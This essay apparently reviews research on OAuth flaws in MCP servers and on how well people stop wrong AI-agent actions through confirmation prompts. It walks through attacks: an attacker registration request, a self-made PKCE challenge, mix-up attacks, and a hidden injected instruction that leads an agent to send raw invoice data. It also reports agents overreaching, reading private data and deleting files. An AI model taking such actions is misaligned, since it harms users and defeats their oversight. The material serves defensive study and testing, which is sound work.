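PKCE does nothing if the attacker started the sign-in himself. One of the paper's cases concerns an MCP server that lets AI tools create, read, update and delete documents in a workspace, much like the file service. It accepted any redirect address and didn't require PKCE. The researchers describe an attacker who writes a link with his own address and no challenge, gets a user to approve it, and exchanges the code for a token. But he could have satisfied a stricter server by adding a challenge of his own:

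```
in the link:       challenge = BASE64URL( SHA-256( attacker's verifier ) )
in the exchange:   stolen code + attacker's verifier
result:            the values match, and the server issues a token
```

Only the redirect check would have stopped the attacker. Zhou and colleagues write that enforcing PKCE would neutralize the most prevalent flaw in their data, but open registration is more common by their count, and PKCE doesn't prevent it.

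A good test would go through the whole sign-in three times:

| Authorization request | Code exchange | Result needed for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed challenge | Matching verifier | The server issues a token |
| Hashed challenge | Wrong verifier | No token |
| No challenge | No verifier | No token |

Testing whether a server rejects a wrong verifier matters most for users whose clients follow the rules, because a server that stores the challenge but never checks the verifier against it gives them no protection. The paper doesn't describe such a test.

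Optional PKCE is an old problem in OAuth. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, a 2022 study in which downgrade attacks worked against 43% of the sign-in providers that supported PKCE. Of the 100 providers in that study, 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed.

### Registration that accepts any address

A tester needs only one request to find the most common flaw:

```
POST /register
{
  "client_name": "The user's usual assistant",
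  "redirect_uris": ["https://attacker.example/callback"]
}
```

Zhou and colleagues count a server as flawed if it replies with a client ID, and 114 of the 119 servers did. With that ID, the attacker can send the user a link to the file service's real sign-in page. If she approves, her authorization code goes to the attacker.

The checks in the authorization flow don't stop this attack:

| Check | Outcome |
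|---|---|
| Does the redirect address match the registered one? | Yes, because the attacker registered it |
| Does the verifier match the challenge? | Yes, because he made both |
| Is the token for the file service? | Yes |
| Did the user approve? | Yes |

MCP requires only that the addresses a stranger registers use HTTPS or localhost, so a conformance test can't fail a server for this flaw. However, seven of the nine CVE numbers are for it, so it counts as a vulnerability in practice even though the specification allows it.

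Zhou and colleagues suggest that servers accept only addresses on an approved list. This works well when everyone connects from desktop programs, which use localhost, but it blocks any web-based assistant the operator hasn't heard of. Dynamic registration was meant to solve that problem.

They also recommend moving to client ID metadata documents, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers now do. An attacker can't add his address to the real assistant's document, but he can publish one on his own website and put a familiar name in it. Servers may refuse domains they don't trust, but they aren't required to. If a server accepts the attacker's domain, the user has to notice that it is unfamiliar.

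Some readers may not want to count permitted behaviour as a flaw. Excluding it weakens the headline result only slightly, because 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) had a PKCE flaw, a consent page that hid the destination, or both.

### Consent pages that hide where the code is sent

When an attacker has registered his own redirect address, the consent page is the user's last chance to stop him. The page shows a familiar name, but the user might become suspicious if it also shows `attacker.example`. On 72 of the 119 servers, the page didn't show the redirect address.

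At least 67 servers must have had both problems:

```
114 + 72 − 119 = 67
```

On those servers, an attacker could register his own address and the user would see nothing on the page to reveal it.

Zhou and colleagues measure this flaw against the recommendation that servers SHOULD warn users when the only redirect address is localhost. The specification has a stronger rule, that authorization servers MUST clearly display the redirect hostname, but it is in the section on metadata documents, and the researchers tested servers through dynamic registration. Under the companion guide, a go-between's own consent page MUST also show the registered address. Eighty-one of the 119 servers passed users on to another company's service, so the guide's rule probably covers many of the 72. For the others, a developer could reasonably argue that no rule applied. Moving the hostname rule out of the metadata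 section would make it clear that it applies to them too.

The researchers' plugin generated the links, but a person had to open each one and check whether the consent page, the address and any warnings appeared in the expected order. A script that controls a browser could do part of this work by searching the page for the hostname, which would catch pages that omit it. The script would be less reliable at judging whether the hostname is shown "clearly", because a page could pass the search with the hostname in pale grey type below the button, where few users would read it.

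### An attack that worked on correct implementations

The mix-up attack, in which a client sends an honest server's authorization code to an attacker, came from a gap in the OAuth standard, so a program could follow the standard exactly and still be vulnerable. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), Fett, Küsters and Schmitz modelled the written standard mathematically and examined what an attacker could do.

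In their version, the attacker changes the user's first request, which may travel over an unencrypted connection. The user chooses an honest sign-in service, but the client treats the attacker's service as her choice. The attack also requires a client that works with several sign-in services, at least one of them malicious. The researchers named two real programs that could accept any sign-in service through dynamic registration. *The Web SSO Standard OpenID Connect* (2017) describes variants of the attack that let an attacker impersonate users and read their data.

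MCP makes the attack easier because the attacker doesn't have to change anybody's request. He can offer a recipe service, for example, and wait for people to connect. Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* also shows why the victim may never find out. In her example, the malicious authorization server exchanges the code, keeps a copy of the access token and passes the token on to the client. The client works normally, and the user sees the expected data.

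Lauber considers two defences. First, a client could use a different redirect address for each authorization server, so that a reply arriving at the wrong address would reveal the attack. This is easy with manual registration but fits badly with metadata documents, which are meant to give every server the same list of addresses. The second defence is the `iss` value, which identifies the server that sent the reply. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett (2022) standardized it in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207), six years after Fett and his colleagues published the attack.

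MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025 without this check. In December 2025, Kaixuan Luo, who had studied mix-up attacks in the wild, supported making `iss` mandatory for MCP in an exchange with Bartlett on the OAuth mailing list (*OAuth 2.1*). Lauber's proposal followed in March 2026, and the client check became a MUST in July. For those sixteen months, a client could follow every authorization rule in MCP, and pass a conformance test written from those rules, but still give an attacker the user's authorization code.

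In an earlier draft of their July text, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explained that the resource parameter doesn't help either, because the attacker's server intercepts the request before it reaches the honest one. Honest servers that omit `iss` still leave a gap, and *Security Considerations*, in the draft of the protocol's next revision, adds nothing that would close it.

A developer can still build a product on a kit that includes the check but never pass the `iss` value from the reply to that check.

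Formal analysis also has limits, because a proof covers only the model and its assumptions. A programmer can still make mistakes when implementing a sound standard. MCP also lets an unfamiliar server specify where the client sends the user, so a proof about ordinary OAuth doesn't automatically apply to MCP.

### Who would have to fix each flaw

Divided by what the rules say, the 335 reported flaws look like this:

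| What the rules say | Flaws included | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by a MUST | PKCE downgrade, open redirect, blind trust, nested context pollution, code replay | 134 | 40% |
| No rule against it | Malicious registration, layer inconsistency | 126 | 38% |
| Depends on the server's role or how the client registers | Hidden destination, weak `state` | 75 | 22% |

Most of the 134 flaws in the top row come from servers not following the specification. The count is slightly high because it includes any servers whose only PKCE fault was accepting the unhashed variant. Operators could fix these flaws without waiting for a new revision of the specification, and automated tests could find nearly all of them.

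The 126 flaws in the middle row come from the specification, as the mix-up attack did. Better tests won't remove them until the maintainers write new rules. The 75 in the last row need clearer rules first, and a person still has to look at the consent pages.

Today's official tests would have caught few of the 134 flaws, because most are in authorization servers and the suite checks little more than the metadata of real authorization servers. A file service could use a Tier 1 kit and still depend on an authorization server that sends authorization codes to any address.

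The nine flaw types also leave out two important ones, accepting a token meant for another service and omitting `iss`. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 119 servers would accept the recipe service's token, or how many protect users from a mix-up.

Zhou and colleagues' plugin already sends many of the requests that a test suite for authorization servers would need. The suite would also need test accounts, an automated way to press "Approve", and operators who agree to run it. The 3,233 servers with no authorization would not be covered unless their customers insisted on it.

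## Do people who are asked to confirm stop the wrong actions?

Even if operators fixed every flaw that Zhou and Zhang's team found in real servers, an assistant could still ask a user to approve deleting her tax records. Several recent experiments have examined how well people handle such requests. In the two that counted wrong approvals directly, participants stopped about 40% to 76% of the wrong actions, depending on what the prompt told them and how the software divided the decisions.

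### One day with an assistant

Yan's experiment is the closest to the tax records case. Yan preregistered the measures and analysis before collecting data, and recruited participants on 4 and 5 August 2026. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They earned $10 each and took about eleven minutes.

Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of inbox and calendar chores, a trip to the airport and evening planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions, with no attacker involved. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

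Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

| Design | People | Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 34 | The participant decided on all 18 actions | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | A model let 8 actions run and referred 10 to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | Four rules that the participant set beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

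Nearly all the required actions went ahead in each design, so participants weren't just refusing everything. After adjustment, standing rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

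The automated-review figure is a warning for anyone who hopes a second model will solve the problem. The reviewing model caught all seven overreach actions, but it could only ask, and participants approved 142 of the 308 resulting requests:

```
overreach stopped = share referred to the user × share the user refused
                  = 1.00 × 0.539
```

### Which actions people let through

Approval varied a great deal from one action to another. The table shows how often people who saw a prompt approved each action:

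| Overreach action | Ask every time | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
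| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The timesheet is the closest match to the tax records. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 12 approved deleting it, even though nobody had asked the assistant to touch it and the prompt included the words "permanently delete".

Some participants who approved the airport call may not have made a mistake. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the participant wanted it. A sensible person might be glad that the assistant checked the flight, and some people want travel insurance. Without the airport call, the share of overreach stopped by people who decided every time rises from 59.6% to 67.6%.

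Some approvals conflicted with what participants had said before the simulated day, when they answered questions about what an assistant should do without asking. In the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach actions where their matching answer had been "never". They may have changed their minds on seeing the particular case, since an old timesheet sounds less important than "an old record of yours".

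At the end, participants marked each action that had run as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Those answers would best show which approvals were wrong, but Yan doesn't report them. The 59.6% is therefore the share of out-of-task actions that people stopped. They probably stopped a larger share of the actions they didn't want.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules should have helped, because people could decide calmly before the assistant did anything. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule settles nothing in advance, so most overreach came back to the participants as prompts:

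```
245   overreach actions (35 people × 7)
 31   stopped by a "never" rule
 15   ran under an "allow" rule
199   went to the participant, who approved 133 and refused 66
```

The problem is clearest in the rules about private information. Every attempt to read private data that day was overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of it without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because participants couldn't know what the assistant would try, but it left the decision for later.

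It is harder to explain why this group then approved 66.8% of the overreach prompts, compared with 40.3% among people who decided every time. Part of the reason may be selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, which left more permissive people to answer. But even counting the actions that "never" rules stopped, 148 of 245 overreach actions (60.4%) ran. Perhaps people who have set a rule feel protected and look less closely at the prompt, but the experiment can't test that.

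People may commit more readily when they are deciding about a real case. Participants in the Conleash study often chose a limited standing approval, but the software offered it alongside a particular action, which is easier to judge than deletion in general.

The rules didn't reliably save time either. Participants who set rules spent an average of 128.8 seconds on permissions, including setup, compared with 142.1 seconds for those who decided every time. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in protection.

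### How far to trust these figures

Yan's participants had no real money, messages or files at stake, and real losses might have made them more careful. On the other hand, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than a decent assistant would attempt, and eleven minutes is too short for people to grow tired of prompts.

Yan is the paper's only author and had no access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation involved no real accounts. These facts don't bias the figures, though with only one author, fewer people probably checked the study's design for mistakes.

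The later recruitment threatens the comparison more directly. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, and these recruits might have differed from the others. Yan therefore repeated the analysis with only the original sample, in which 16 people had standing rules. The gap between standing rules and asking every time was 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create it.

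Yan's prompts were also unusually good. They described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and hid the technical tool name behind an icon. Real prompts may show a tool name and a line of code, so people may well stop fewer wrong actions when using them.

### 290 reports of agents and files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what real prompts look like. The researchers analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub. They removed duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

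User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions run without approving each one, sometimes by switching on "YOLO mode". In 31, the confirmation prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of shell commands and included an option to skip future prompts for the editing command. Short prompts can be just as uninformative. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code is in that file, but the prompt shows none of it.

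These reports can't tell anyone how often confirmation fails, because a failure rate needs a count of all the prompts:

```
failure rate = wrong actions approved / all wrong actions that users were asked about
```

People report it when an agent wipes their drive, but rarely when they read a prompt and press "No". The 31 reports of uninformative prompts could therefore come from a hundred or a million wrong actions that users had the chance to stop.

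The same gap affects the figure for automatic approval, which appears in 28% of the reports. That figure doesn't show whether automatic approval makes losses more likely, because if 28% of all sessions also used it, the reports would show no added danger. There is good reason to think it is dangerous, since nobody is there to refuse an action, but the count doesn't measure how dangerous.

The reports show that the losses can be serious. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data that the user could not fully recover.

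### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to prompts as they pile up. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle requests from agents. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

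Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, since a perfectly attentive user would approve just as many if 93% of the actions were fine.

In the same survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. This is an argument for asking rarely, and only about such actions.

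Software could also learn to answer permission prompts for the user. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what data an assistant could share in imagined situations. A model trained on their answers predicted further decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which could remove many prompts. But the researchers also found that participants often granted too much or too little access, and a model that learns from such decisions will reproduce users' mistakes along with their preferences.

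This problem was known long before AI agents. Computer security research from 2010 to 2013 found that few people paid attention to permission screens when they installed phone apps, and that people tended to accept consent boxes that looked familiar. More hopefully, it also found that the design of a warning made a large difference.

### What the prompt tells the user

A confirmation prompt can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs to know to spot a wrong action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to her auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user cannot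 tell from the request that it breaks her instruction.

The researchers had 80 volunteers approve or refuse such requests, 20 with each of four prompts. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
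| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't flag this as a violation, so the user still had to compare those details with her instruction.

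Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The better arrangement may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 points and the interval around it included zero. With the better prompts, people also refused a few more legitimate requests and took about twice as long as they did with the short description. At these speeds, forty decisions would take 22 minutes instead of 11.

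An MCP file service that asks "Delete 3 files?" gives the user about as much information as the first prompt. Only the host has the user's original instruction to show beside the action, and it would also need a reliable record of what the agent had done. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a user would get no useful warning about the rest.

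This evidence is promising but limited. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and didn't preregister the analysis. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests were bad, so they were probably more alert than someone tidying her files.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested people in a more natural frame of mind. They gave 303 participants ordinary jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, with the help of agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual:

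| Warning | Participants who noticed something, or weren't sure |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A pop-up that interrupted when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Interrupting people seems to help, but three quarters of those interrupted still noticed nothing. The pop-up also depends on software that can recognize suspicious output. The exact differences between groups are somewhat uncertain, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and appears to give group sizes of 183, 60 and 60 in another.

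These participants were noticing problems, not approving actions, so their results don't directly give a rate of wrong approvals. But most people who use an assistant are trying to get something done, as these participants were, and aren't looking for attacks.

### When prompts worked well

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. In one arrangement, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, the software also asked them to check at intermediate points, which it chose by weighing the time spent on checks against the time spent redoing work. The intermediate checks cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

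Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 12-step task. The agent has to redo two steps if the user checks after step 4, but ten if she checks at the end. A prompt to check partway through is useful because she can see the result so far, and each mistake she catches early saves her work.

The method counts a mistake as lost time, but spending more time can't restore a deleted tax record. The check therefore has to come before any irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only afterwards notifies the user but gives them no control.

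The alternative is to make the action reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could reject them.

Reviewing deleted files gives a user a second chance to catch a mistake, but she still has to spot it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who checked the work of coding agents. They ran tests and looked at the output, but missed defects that produced no visible failure because they never ran the check that would have exposed them. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. The user could similarly miss a wrongly deleted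 file if she read down a list of plausible names without opening any of the files.

### A trial with a pass mark

A conformance test can check that a prompt appears and that the service waits for an answer. All seven designs in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues could have passed such a test, because their prompts appeared when they should have. With these designs, people stopped between 39.6% and 75.8% of the wrong actions, depending on the design.

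A usability trial can measure whether people stop the wrong actions, because it shows them the prompt and records what they do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they need and whether they recover from errors.

For the file service, a developer could recruit 30 people who resemble its customers and give each a mock account full of documents. Each participant asks the assistant to remove duplicates. The assistant proposes forty deletions, one at a time, and one of them is a tax record with no other copy. The product has to meet two marks:

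- at least 27 of the 30 participants refuse to delete the tax record
- participants approve at least 95% of the genuine duplicates

The second mark is meant to catch wrongful refusals, as with a reviewing model. The developer should also ask participants afterwards whether they wanted to keep the file, to settle what counts as a wrong approval.

None of the designs in the two experiments stopped 90% of the wrong actions, so many products would probably fail a 90% requirement. That would be too strict for a call to the airport, but it seems reasonable for permanent deletion, since the developer can respond by adding a way to restore files.

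The result of a trial is less certain than that of a protocol test. Suppose people would refuse the tax record 92% of the time with one prompt and 80% of the time with another. By chance, the better prompt would fall short of the required 27 refusals out of 30 in about 22% of trials, and the worse one would reach that number in about 12%. A larger trial would reduce these errors but cost more.

The result also applies only to the prompt, the kind of user and the mix of actions in the trial, so a developer who rewrites the prompt needs to test it again. A single session provides little evidence about approval fatigue, so testers should repeat the trial with the same people after a few weeks of ordinary use, when pressing "Allow" has become a habit.
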